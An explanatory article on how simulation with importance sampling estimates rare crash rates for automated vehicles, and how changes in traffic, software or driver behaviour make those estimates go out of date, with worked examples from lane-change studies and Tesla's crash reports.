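# Simulated crash rates for automated vehicles when traffic conditions change

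## How simulation estimates a rare crash rate

An automated vehicle is a car in which software does some or all of the driving. Before these vehicles are widely used, developers and regulators want to know how often they will crash, but road testing is a slow way to find out because crashes are rare. Human drivers in the United States had about one police-reported crash for every 530,000 miles in 2013 and one fatal crash for every 99 million. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* that, for a driver with average mileage, this equals one reported crash every 38 years of driving and one fatal crash every 6,877 years.

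Simulated miles are easier to accumulate than real ones, but a simulated car in realistic traffic crashes about as rarely as the real one would. Nearly all the computing therefore goes to uneventful driving. To avoid this, developers sample dangerous traffic situations far more often than they occur, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This gives a crash rate for one assumed pattern of traffic. That pattern changes when driving habits shift over the years, a service expands to another city, or winter comes. How accurate the estimate remains depends on how the developer calculated it.

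### Scenarios, traffic and crashes

A scenario is one short traffic encounter, described by a few variables. For example, when a car cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle, Zhao and colleagues describe the moment it crosses the lane marking by its speed, the gap between its rear and the front of the automated vehicle, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed (the seconds left until impact if neither car changes speed). *Generating Edge Cases for Testing Autonomous Vehicles Using Real-World Data* separates three levels of description. A functional scenario is a phrase such as "a car cuts in", a logical scenario adds ranges and distributions for the variables, and a concrete scenario gives every variable a value. From here on, "scenario" means a concrete scenario, since that is what a simulator runs.

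The traffic distribution describes how likely each scenario x is to occur on the road. The developer assumed a probability density p0(x) when designing the test. It assigns a high density to common scenarios, such as cut-ins at 40 metres, and a low density to rare ones, such as cut-ins at 4 metres. The distribution at a later date, p1, may differ.

The crash set contains all the scenarios in which the tested driving system crashes. It depends on the system, not on the traffic. Better brakes shrink the set, while a rise in aggressive cut-ins leaves it unchanged but makes the car encounter scenarios in it more often. If a system behaves partly at random, the same scenario may end in a crash on one run and not on the next. Each scenario is then assigned a crash probability between 0 and 1 instead of being counted as in or out of the set, and the mathematics below hardly changes.

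The probability of a crash in one encounter, P, is the share of p0 that falls inside the crash set. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) defines it as the summed probability of the crash scenarios. With continuous variables the sum becomes an integral:

P = ∫ I(x) p0(x) dx

where I(x) equals 1 inside the crash set and 0 outside it.

P is a probability per encounter, and the public cares about miles. The conversion needs one more figure, the number of encounters per mile:

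crash rate = encounters per mile × P

If a relevant cut-in happens once every 7.64 miles and 6.7 in a million of them end in a crash, multiplying the two rates gives slightly under 0.9 cut-in crashes per million miles, or about one every 1.1 million miles. (Both inputs come from the lane-change study below.) The crash rate for driving as a whole is the sum of such products over cut-ins, car-following, pedestrian crossings and every other kind of encounter. Traffic affects both how often encounters happen and how dangerous they are.

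### Why ordinary simulation takes so long

The obvious way to estimate P is ordinary Monte Carlo simulation: draw n scenarios from p0, simulate each one, and divide the number of crashes by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole exercise it would average out at P. The trouble is the scatter around that average. Each run amounts to the toss of a very lopsided coin, so the fraction of crashes has variance P(1 − P)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative error:

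relative error = √((1 − P) / (nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP)

For rare events, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on nP, the expected number of crashes in the sample. A hundred crashes give a relative error of 10%, and ten thousand give 1%. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 1% therefore takes ten billion runs. *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) uses this example to show why the approach is impractical.

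In practice a tester fixes a confidence level and a relative half-width β, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by P, and runs the simulation until it meets both. The half-width is z times the relative error, where z is 1.28 for 80% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. Solving for n gives

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (1 − P)/P

Zhao and colleagues chose 80% confidence and a half-width of 20%. The factor z²/β² is then about 41, so ordinary simulation must run until it has produced roughly 41 crashes. This standard is lenient; 95% confidence and a half-width of 10% would require about 384 crashes and nine times as much computing.

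### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets round the shortage of crashes by drawing scenarios from a more dangerous distribution. This sampling distribution, written q and also called the proposal, puts much more probability on small gaps and short times to collision than real traffic does. Counting crashes under q would of course give an absurdly high rate. So each crash counts only in proportion to its importance weight, the density of the scenario under the traffic distribution divided by its density under the sampling distribution:

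w(x) = p0(x) / q(x)

As a made-up example, suppose that one cut-in in 100,000 is hard, and that the tested system crashes in two thirds of hard cut-ins and never otherwise. A tester sets q so that one cut-in in ten is hard. Hard cut-ins are then 10,000 times too common, so each gets a weight of 0.0001. In 1,000 runs, the tester sees about 100 hard cut-ins and 67 crashes. The weights of those crashes add up to 0.0067, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 6.7 crashes per million cut-ins, which matches the true rate in this example. Ordinary simulation would need about 150,000 runs per crash, on average.

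In general the estimate is the average of I(x)w(x) over n scenarios drawn from q. The proof that it is unbiased takes one line. The expected value of I(x)w(x) under q is

∫ I(x) [p0(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) p0(x) dx = P

because q cancels. The argument never requires q to be a good choice. A poor q costs more runs, but the long-run average stays correct.

The cancellation fails wherever q is zero, so q must give some probability to every crash scenario that p0 can produce. Suppose a tester simulates only gaps under 20 metres, but the system also crashes at 25 metres when the closing speed is high. Those crashes never enter the sample, so the estimate is too low by exactly their share of P, and further runs only make the wrong figure more precise. Strictly, q only needs to be above zero within the crash set, but since nobody knows the crash set beforehand, it is safest to keep q above zero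 wherever p0 is. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) splits the range of each variable into pieces and adjusts how often q draws from each piece. If a tuning round produced no crash in some piece, that piece's share fell to zero and stayed there in all later rounds. To prevent this, the paper sets a minimum share, for example 1%.

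Coverage makes the estimate right on average, and the weights decide how fast it settles. The run-count formula for importance sampling is

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (E[I(x)w(x)²]/P² − 1)

with the expectation E taken under q. If q equals p0, every weight is 1 and the formula collapses into the one for ordinary simulation. The saving is largest when crashes are frequent under q and their weights are small and much alike. It shrinks, or turns into a loss, when q seldom draws a kind of crash that p0 produces fairly often. Such a crash then arrives once in a long while with an enormous weight, and the estimate jumps. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, puts both sides bluntly: done well, importance sampling turns an intractable problem into an easy one, and it can also give infinite variance.

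### Tuning the sampling distribution

There is a perfect q, and it is useless in practice. It is the traffic distribution restricted to the crash set and scaled up to total 1:

q*(x) = I(x) p0(x) / P

Every scenario drawn from q* ends in a crash, and every crash has the same weight, P. A single run would therefore give the exact answer, which is why statisticians call q* the zero-variance distribution. But writing down q* requires already knowing P, which the test is meant to find, so q* serves as a target to approximate. Its formula also contains p0 and the crash set, so the target changes whenever the traffic pattern or the driving system does.

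The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1999, looks for a workable q close to that target. The tester picks a family of distributions with a few adjustable parameters and searches for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from q*, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Although q* is unknown, the search needs only simulated crashes and their weights:

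1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current q and simulate them.
2. Keep the crashes and compute the weight p0(x)/q(x) of each.
3. Choose the member of the family that makes these weighted crashes most likely. For an exponential distribution this is simple: the new mean is the weighted average of the variable among the crashes.
4. Repeat with the new q until the parameters settle, then run a larger batch and compute the estimate from it.

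The tuning batches can be far smaller than the last one. Kroese and colleagues suggest 1,000 draws against 100,000.

If crashes occur in 6.7 encounters per million, only about one in 300 batches of 500 scenarios drawn from p0 will contain a crash, so step 3 will usually have no crashes to use. One solution is to start with an informed guess at a dangerous q. Another is to start with a milder event and tighten it each round. Kroese and colleagues demonstrate this on a project of ten activities with random durations, where the rare event is a total length of at least 20. Each round tunes q to the longest tenth of the current batch, then draws the next batch from the new q. The cutoff for the longest tenth was 7.05 in the first batch, then 11.09, 14.69 and 17.87, and the fifth round reached 20. A final batch of a million draws put the probability at 1.72 in a million with a relative error of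 2%. Ordinary simulation with the same number of draws gave 3 in a million with a relative error of 60%. For cut-ins, Huang and colleagues did the equivalent by counting near misses as crashes in the early rounds, when the gap or time to collision fell below a positive threshold, and lowering the thresholds round by round.

Multilevel splitting, the main alternative, also works through a chain of milder events but does not need a parametric q. The tester draws scenarios from p0 and ranks them by how close they came to a crash, measured for example by the smallest gap. The algorithm keeps the most dangerous tenth, copies them and varies them at random, so that the new set follows p0 restricted to scenarios at least as dangerous as the cut-off. It then ranks the new set and again keeps a tenth. The crash probability is the product of the fractions. For example, five rounds that each keep a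 tenth, followed by a set in which two thirds crash, give 6.7 in a million. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, place splitting in one of the two main branches of rare-event sampling; the other is adaptive importance sampling, such as the cross-entropy method. Their technique borrows from both and replaces the hard cut-offs of splitting with smooth ones. Splitting still starts from p0, and its estimate is still a probability under p0.

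### The Michigan lane-change study

Most work that uses importance sampling to estimate crash rates for automated vehicles builds on a 2016 study by Zhao and colleagues at Michigan, who believed they were the first to combine the technique with cross-entropy tuning to build safety tests for such vehicles. *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2006) had already applied an adaptive form of importance sampling to a simple cruise-control problem. The 2016 study added a traffic distribution drawn from a very large set of real encounters and a complete method for estimating a crash rate from those recordings.

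The recordings came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a programme that logged everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for more than two years. Of its 2,842 vehicles, 98 sedans carried a camera system that measured the distance to other cars and the position of the lane markings. Zhao and colleagues extracted 403,581 lane changes in which another car moved in ahead of one of these sedans, with both cars travelling at 2 to 40 metres per second and no more than 75 metres apart. In 173,692 of them, the sedan was closing in on the car ahead. Only these went into the model, because a growing gap poses no immediate threat. They occurred over about 1.33 million miles of driving, or one per 7.64 miles.

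To turn the closing lane changes into p0, the researchers used the inverses of the gap and the time to collision. Inverting them puts the dangerous cases, those with small gaps and little time, in the right tail of each distribution, which standard formulas describe well. Software compared 17 families of distributions for the inverse gap, and a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, fitted best. For the inverse time to collision, a Pareto and an exponential distribution fitted almost equally well, and the researchers chose the exponential because it is simpler. Its mean falls as speed rises. They took the speed of the car cutting in directly from the recorded frequencies. At a given speed, the gap and the time to collision were only weakly related, so the researchers drew the two independently.

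The driving system under test was a model that combined adaptive cruise control with automatic emergency braking. The emergency braking was based on track tests of a 2011 Volvo V60, and the paper warns that it may not represent the production system well. The car cutting in kept a constant speed, and a crash occurred when the gap between the two cars reached zero. The group also estimated the rates of conflicts, in which the automated vehicle enters a zone around the other car that extends 30 feet behind its bumper, and of moderate-to-fatal injuries, which they calculated from the closing speed at impact.

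Cross-entropy tuning ran separately for low, medium and high speeds, with 500 simulated lane changes per round for crashes and 100 for conflicts. For conflicts, which depend directly on distance, the tuning shifted the distribution of gaps and left time to collision nearly as it was in natural traffic. For crashes, it shifted time to collision and left the gaps nearly unchanged, because this system's emergency braking triggers on time to collision, and that determines whether it crashes. Tuning for a system with a different trigger would have produced a different distribution.

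With the stopping rule of 80% confidence and a 20% half-width, the distances came out as follows.

| Event | Miles in natural traffic | Simulated miles with importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 times |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 times |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 times |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of this reduction. The rest comes from simulating only the few seconds after the other car crosses the lane marking, whereas the natural mileage includes the 7.64 miles of driving between one closing lane change and the next. Zhao and colleagues also give the number of runs needed for conflicts, 364 with importance sampling and 5,900 without, so the two effects can be separated. Importance sampling accounts for a factor of about 16, and skipping the driving between lane changes accounts for the remaining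 factor of about 170. For crashes, which are much rarer, the share due to sampling must be far larger.

These figures also give the crash probability, P. At 7.64 miles per closing lane change, 47.1 million miles contain about 6.2 million closing lane changes. By the run-count formula, ordinary simulation needs about 41/P runs under this stopping rule, so P is roughly 41 divided by 6.2 million, or about 7 crashes per million closing lane changes. Zhao and colleagues do not state this probability. It is calculated here from the published mileage and is accurate to one significant digit at best.

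A year later, Huang and colleagues modeled the same lane changes with more flexible curves, fitting the bulk and the tail of each distribution separately. They compared methods by number of simulation runs, which isolates the effect of sampling. Ordinary simulation would have taken 55 million runs, an exponential q took 12,320, and their piecewise q took 7,840. Tuning took more runs than the estimates themselves, another 30,000 for the exponential q and 24,000 for the piecewise q. With tuning included, ordinary simulation needs about 1,700 times as many runs as the piecewise method, rather than the reported 7,000 times.

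The later study estimated a crash probability of 7.4 in ten million per lane change, about a ninth of the value implied by the earlier study. The curves differ, and the simulated vehicles may differ in detail too, so the gap cannot be attributed to one cause. It is far larger than the 20% half-width because the stopping rule measures only the scatter from a finite number of runs, assuming that p0 and the driving system are exactly right.

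The same limit applies to the check that Zhao and colleagues ran on their method. They also ran the ordinary simulation and showed that both estimates converge on the same value. This is good evidence that the weights work correctly, but it is no evidence that p0 matches real traffic, because both simulations draw on the same p0. The speed distribution, the two fitted curves and the figure of 7.64 miles all come from 98 cars around one Michigan city over a little more than two years. The tuning also uses p0, through the weights, so the sampling distribution reflects the same place and time.

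### Samplers since 2016

A cut-in of this kind needs only one random draw, when the car crosses the marking, but most traffic unfolds over many moments. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to a lead car whose acceleration the simulator draws afresh at every time step. It again used Safety Pilot data, and cut the test duration by a factor of 300 to 100,000. *Flow to Rare Events* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced the simple families for q with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that transform a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its density computable. In its car-following trial, this reduced the number of tests by 86.1%, or about sevenfold. These reductions are hard to compare between papers because importance sampling helps more when the event is rarer.

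*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* moved from single encounters to whole streams of traffic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that approach as part of a safety assessment by outside testers. At each time step, their simulator looks for the surrounding vehicle most likely to cause a crash. It scores each possible manoeuvre by multiplying its natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a collision. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and leaves the others to drive naturally. The weight of a run is the product, over all time steps, of each manoeuvre's natural probability divided by its probability in the test, so vehicles that drive naturally contribute a factor of 1.

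The numerator of each of those factors still comes from a traffic model that the tester fitted beforehand to recorded driving. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the traffic distribution is known, so it can find only failures that occur within the traffic they modelled.

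## Which changes cause which errors

Researchers use "distribution shift" for almost any difference between the data behind an estimate and the conditions in which someone later applies it. For a simulated crash rate the term is too broad, because it covers errors that need different repairs. It helps to write out everything in the crash rate that can change:

crash rate = λ ∫ c(x) p(x) dx

Here λ is the number of encounters per mile, and c(x), the probability of a crash in scenario x, replaces the indicator I(x). As with p0 and p1, the subscript 0 refers to the time of the test and 1 to the present.

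A change in λ or p is an exposure change, in which scenarios occur more or less often but the system behaves as before in each one. A change in c is a response change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes the same distinction for machine learning in general. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input does not. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same and the labelling changes. For a crash rate, the input is the scenario and the label is "crash" or "no crash".

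### When only the traffic changes

In the earlier made-up example, one cut-in in 100,000 is hard and the system crashes in two thirds of the hard ones. If hard cut-ins become twice as common, the true crash probability rises from 6.7 to 13.3 per million cut-ins. The rate under p0 is still correct for the old traffic, but a developer who keeps publishing it reports half the true rate for the new traffic. Running more simulations under p0 does not correct this error. With a half-width of 20%, the confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 8.0 per million. A hundred times as many runs would narrow it to between 6.5 and 6.8, still far from 13.3.

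Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, give the general formula for road tests in which the same driving software meets a different mix of scenarios. If nobody corrects for the mix, the mean squared error of the average result is

Δ² + σ²/n

where Δ is the difference between the true averages under the two mixes, σ² is the variance of a single result and n is the number of results. Only the second term falls as n grows.

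If the developer knows p1, they can correct the estimate by keeping each stored run's outcome and changing its weight to p1(x)/q(x). In the example, the weight of each hard cut-in rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the same 67 crashes in 1,000 runs give a crash rate of 13.4 per million. The estimate is unbiased again, provided that q also covers the crash scenarios under p1. It may still be unstable because the tester tuned q for p0. This sampling mismatch adds scatter, which more runs reduce, though sometimes very slowly.

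### When the response changes

New weights cannot correct for a change in c, because they multiply outcomes that the old system produced. If a software update makes the vehicle crash in a scenario where it previously didn't crash, the stored outcome is 0 and stays 0 under any weight. A crash that the update prevents is still counted. Lu and colleagues set two conditions for reweighting. The old data must cover every type of scenario in the new mix, and the expected result for each type must be the same in both. A response change breaks the second condition.

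After a software update, the developer has to simulate the scenarios again. If each scenario is a single draw from q, the old scenarios and their weights remain valid, because neither depends on the system under test. But the update also changes the crash set, so a q tuned to the old system may miss many of the crashes.

Other drivers can change the response too. In the Michigan lane-change model, the car that cuts in keeps a constant speed. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a recorded case in which it did not. A driver moved in 7.6 metres ahead of a Waymo robotaxi that was closing at 3 metres per second, which left 2.5 seconds to a collision. The driver then braked, and by the end of the merge the gap was 5 metres and the time to collision was 1.1 seconds. If such braking became more common, the same gap and speeds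 at the lane marking would lead to a crash more often, even with p and the vehicle's software unchanged.

### The error as a sum

The difference between a published crash rate and the present one also includes errors that existed on the day of the test. The tester has only fitted traffic inputs, λ̂ and p̂, and a simulated crash probability s(x) in place of the real c0(x). If R(λ, p, c) denotes the formula above, the total error is the sum of five differences.

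| Part of the error | Difference | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation noise | published estimate − R(λ̂, p̂, s) | More runs or a better q |
| Input uncertainty | R(λ̂, p̂, s) − R(λ0, p0, s) | More recordings of the same traffic |
| Simulator error | R(λ0, p0, s) − R(λ0, p0, c0) | A more faithful simulator |
| Exposure change | R(λ0, p0, c0) − R(λ1, p1, c0) | Current traffic data and new weights |
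| Response change | R(λ1, p1, c0) − R(λ1, p1, c1) | New runs with the current behaviour |

Each line subtracts the quantity that the next line starts with, so the lines add up to the published estimate minus the present rate. A positive total means the published rate is too high. The parts can have opposite signs, so some may be large even when the total is near zero. Sampling mismatch has no separate line because it increases the simulation noise.

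Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a similar sum to explain why prediction models lose accuracy. In one example, a model that predicts who has a job was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. They compare the two states only on kinds of people who are common in both, because there are no West Virginia data on kinds of people who do not live there. Simulation is less restrictive because a tester can run the old software in a scenario that never occurred under p0, as long as the simulator can represent it.

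The amount of a change attributed to exposure or to response depends on which is calculated first, and either order is valid. Suppose that hard cut-ins double and a software update halves the chance of a crash in each, from two thirds to one third. The overall crash probability stays at 6.7 per million. If the developer changes the traffic first, exposure adds 6.7 per million and response removes 6.7. If the developer changes the software first, response removes 3.3 per million and exposure adds 3.3.

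Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates in populations of different ages, and the method of Evelyn Kitagawa is a standard solution. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* applies it to births grouped by the mother's age and by single or multiple pregnancy:

Δ = Σ (C_B − C_A) × (M_A + M_B)/2 + Σ (M_B − M_A) × (C_A + C_B)/2

C is a group's share of all births, M is the stillbirth rate within the group, and A and B are the two populations. For crashes, the groups are types of scenario, C is how often each occurs and M is its crash probability. The formula averages the results from the two orders, so in the example exposure adds 5 per million and response removes 5. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* also describes Kitagawa's three-part version, which has a separate term for the interaction. In the example, it gives 6.7 for exposure,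 −3.3 for response and −3.3 for the interaction. A developer who wants to know what an update achieves in today's traffic should compare both versions under p1 instead of averaging.

### Errors that were there from the start

Input uncertainty is easy to confuse with an exposure change, since both make the traffic distribution wrong. In *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019) measured its effect by estimating a known quantity, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 5, from a distribution fitted to a limited sample. With 100 data points, a 95% confidence interval that allowed only for simulation noise contained the true value in 1.8% of trials. With 10,000 data points, it did so in 19%. Intervals that also allowed for the fitting error contained the true value in 94% to 96% of trials.

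The same researchers then fitted a model of cut-ins at about 30 metres per second to 12,304 recorded lane changes. Allowing for the fitting error raised the upper end of the interval for the crash probability by a factor of about 1.5. Running more simulations narrowed only the part of the interval due to simulation error. To account for the fitting error without new runs, they refitted the traffic model to many resampled versions of the data and reweighted the stored runs each time, as a developer would when moving from p0 to p1. However, the method assumes that the recordings come from the traffic of interest. More recordings of old traffic make the estimate of p0 more precise but don't change the gap between p0 and p1.

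A simulator error and a response change both make the crash probability within a scenario wrong, but running the scenarios again in the same simulator reproduces the simulator error. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) distinguishes this bias from the random variation of a finite sample and recommends reconfiguring the simulator when the bias is too large. The main danger is a simulator that is more benign than reality. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), such a simulator creates false confidence because failures of the real system never appear in it.

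### The same event in different classes

Whether an event counts as an exposure change or a response change depends partly on which variables describe a scenario.

**More cut-ins with the same gaps.** If closing cut-ins come every 3.82 miles instead of every 7.64, with the same gaps and speeds, the crash rate doubles from about 0.9 to 1.8 per million miles. P, the probability of a crash per cut-in, stays at 6.7 per million. The developer only has to update λ, the number of cut-ins per mile, and can keep the existing runs and weights. A test that compares the old and new gaps would not detect this change, so detecting it also requires counting the cut-ins.

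Doubling the rate is correct only if the encounters stay separate. If a second car cuts in while the vehicle is still braking for the first, the crash probability may be higher than an estimate based on the gap and speeds alone. When each scenario contains only one cut-in, this is a response change. In the traffic-stream simulation that Liu and colleagues propose, a scenario includes the movements of all surrounding vehicles, including the second car, so the whole effect is an exposure change.

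**Rain.** Hodge and colleagues list more rain or fog than the designers expected among the causes of covariate shift. For a crash rate this is true only if rain is one of the recorded variables. Suppose the system crashes in 50% of hard cut-ins on dry roads and 90% on wet ones, and that 10% of hard cut-ins happen on wet roads. If the test draws the weather at random without recording it, the crash probability of a hard cut-in is

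0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%

In a wet season, when the share on wet roads rises to 30%, c rises to 62%, although the system behaves as it did before on either surface. If the weather was recorded, the developer could get 62% from the old simulations by giving the wet runs three times their old weight and the dry runs seven ninths of theirs.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for hidden variables that influence both the inputs and the outcome. When the distribution of such a variable changes, the observed relation between input and outcome can change even though every underlying mechanism stays the same. Rain may well be such a variable, since drivers may also leave longer gaps on wet roads. One wet month would then change both p and c. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out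 that a stable relation still exists for each value of the hidden variable, but that it cannot be found from data that omit the variable. If the simulator has only dry roads, the 50% figure was already too low on the day of the test, so the error is a simulator error.

**A new kind of road user.** Electric scooters might appear in a city whose recordings contain none. This is an exposure change, because the vehicle would have reacted to a scooter in some way even before any appeared. But if q never draws scooters, there are no stored runs with scooters to reweight, so the estimate omits every scooter crash. Cai and colleagues put poor performance on rare or unseen cases in a separate term of their sum, and their remedy is to collect such cases.

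If the tester instead describes everyone who crosses the road only by distance and speed, a scooter at 5 metres per second looks identical to a bicycle at the same speed, and p may hardly change. If the vehicle detects scooters later than bicycles, the data will show a higher crash probability in familiar scenarios, which is a response change.

**More automated vehicles in traffic.** As the share of automated vehicles grows, the tested vehicle will more often have another one in front of it. If automated vehicles cut in at different distances than human drivers do, p changes. If they also brake differently after cutting in, c changes too, unless the scenario includes the type of the vehicle cutting in or its full trajectory.

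Human drivers may also adapt. Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars in the same recordings. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres ahead of the human-driven cars. Drivers may be reacting to the automated car, but the difference is one of exposure because the gap is a scenario variable. A p0 recorded from human-driven cars, like the one in the Michigan study, could therefore be wrong for an automated car as soon as it is deployed.

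It is less clear whether these drivers cause more danger. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% against 14.4%. Time to collision did not differ significantly between the two groups, but it could be calculated for only 61 of the 706 cut-ins. The Waymo cars also keep a longer distance from the car ahead, which may make room for such cut-ins. In an overtaking experiment, *In the driver's mind* (2024) found no change in drivers' behaviour when the oncoming car was automated. Two earlier studies found that participants accepted shorter gaps, but both had told them how the automated cars would behave.

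**A software update** can change which scenarios a vehicle meets as well as how it responds to them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that stays out of other drivers' blind spots, which makes cut-ins less likely. If a scenario begins when the other car crosses the lane marking, an update that teaches the vehicle to avoid blind spots changes λ and may also change p and c. Simulating the new software only on the old cut-ins would then miss part of the benefit. If a scenario instead begins minutes earlier, with the surrounding traffic in place, the same update is purely a response change.

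Recording more variables thus turns some response changes into exposure changes, which new weights can correct. However, the traffic distribution then has more dimensions and takes more data to fit. Some response change will usually remain. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) describes the same problem in studies moved from one population to another, where shifts in the observed variables do not fully explain the total shift.

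### Road mix in Tesla's crash reports, 2018 to 2021

Leaving out road type can change what a crash rate means. From 2018, the carmaker Tesla published quarterly figures for average miles between crashes. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) used the reports from the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2021 to compare driving with Autopilot, which steered and controlled speed under the driver's supervision, with manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. (The abstract calls these Level 3 and Level 2 automation, but the article classifies them as Level 2 and Level 1.) Averaged over the eleven quarters, the crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot.

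The Autopilot miles and the manual miles came from different mixes of roads. In a study of 28 cars, most of them Teslas and many driven around Boston, 93% of the Autopilot distance was on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall counted as freeways, compared with 30% of the manual distance. A separate study of about 3,500 American drivers found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

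Goodall used this ratio to work out what each rate would be if 28% of the miles were on freeways, the share in the larger study. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its freeway rate, then

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9

so f is about 22.3, and the rate on other roads is about 44.9. Mixing these in proportions of 28% and 72% gives 38.6. The same steps raise the manual figure only from 48.8 to 49.5, because its road mix was already close to the target. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, the average falls from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 the adjusted Autopilot rate was the higher of the two.

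This example compares two ways of driving in the same period, but the arithmetic is the same as for a change in exposure over time. It also shows how much a correction can depend on sparse data. Roads other than freeways made up 7% of Autopilot's miles and 72% of the adjusted mix, so the adjustment gives them about ten times as much weight. Tesla did not publish separate crash figures for these roads, so Goodall had to assume that the ratio of 2.01 also held for Autopilot. If the ratio were 3 for Autopilot alone, its adjusted rate for early 2021 would be about 51, slightly worse than the rate for manual driving.

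The remaining 10% cannot be attributed to Autopilot either, because the reports did not separate miles by weather or congestion, and drivers often switched Autopilot off before riskier maneuvers such as changing lanes or leaving a freeway. Tesla changed its reporting categories in the following quarter and has kept updating the software, so the figures describe Autopilot as people used it between 2018 and 2021.

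## Where the traffic model comes from and how it becomes outdated

In a simulation of full traffic, a scenario contains everything the surrounding drivers do over seconds or minutes. Nobody has enough recordings to fit a density directly to such scenarios, the way the 2016 lane-change study did for a single moment. Testers therefore assemble p0 from a map, a traffic volume, a model of ordinary driving and a model of drivers' mistakes. These parts come from different sources and years, so they go out of date separately.

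### OpenPilot on a simulated highway

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) made an early estimate of this kind in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They tested OpenPilot, an open-source system from Comma AI that steers and controls speed on highways while the driver supervises.

Each simulation put a car running OpenPilot on a kilometre of virtual highway with five other vehicles for up to ten seconds. Each scenario was generated from 426 random numbers. Four set the weather, 18 set the starting positions and speeds of the six vehicles, and the other 404 set how the surrounding drivers behaved, as weights in a neural network that imitates human drivers. Earlier studies had validated the approach on NGSIM, a set of highway recordings from the US Department of Transportation. All five drivers in a run shared the same weights, so they all had the same driving style.

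A run counted as a failure if the time to collision with any vehicle fell below 0.1 seconds. This includes the narrowest near misses as well as crashes, so the result is not strictly a crash rate. The researchers used multilevel splitting to find failures, then trained a normalizing flow on them to serve as q. Their estimate had about a hundredth of the variance of an estimate from the same number of ordinary simulation runs.

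Roughly one run in 10,000 failed. At an average speed of 20 metres per second, a ten-second run covers 200 metres, so there was about one failure per 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles).

The recorded highways affect this figure through the 404 weights, which determine how often a car ahead brakes hard or a car in the next lane moves over at short range, and therefore how often OpenPilot has to react quickly. On a highway where people follow more closely, the same software would fail at a different rate.

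The rest of p0 came from assumed formulas. Starting speeds ranged from 15 to 25 metres per second (34 to 56 miles per hour), which is slow for an American highway. The formula for clouds and rain produced rain in about 42% of the runs. The failures fell into four groups, two with direct sunlight on the camera and two with rain, so a drier p0 would produce fewer rain failures and perhaps more from sunlight.

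Norden and colleagues acknowledge that their search is unbiased only relative to p0, and they call building and validating p0 an open research question. Their simulator also introduced error because it had no radar. Most cars with OpenPilot use radar, so a real car might avoid some of the simulated crashes.

### Ordinary driving and injected errors

A group at the University of Michigan has since built a more detailed traffic model and calibrated it to crash records. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-source simulator of the same name. Liu and colleagues use the simulator for their Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates a crash rate over whole trips.

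The base layer is ordinary driving. At each time step, the model assigns a probability to every manoeuvre that a surrounding vehicle could make, given the current positions and speeds. The probability of a whole scenario is the product of these:

p0(x) = P(s₀) × P(u₀ | s₀) × P(u₁ | s₁) × … × P(u_T | s_T)

where s is the state of the traffic at each step and u is the set of manoeuvres the surrounding vehicles make. The formula assumes that drivers' next moves depend only on the present state. A driver who has sat behind a lorry for ten minutes is no more likely to overtake than one who has just arrived, unless the state includes the waiting time.

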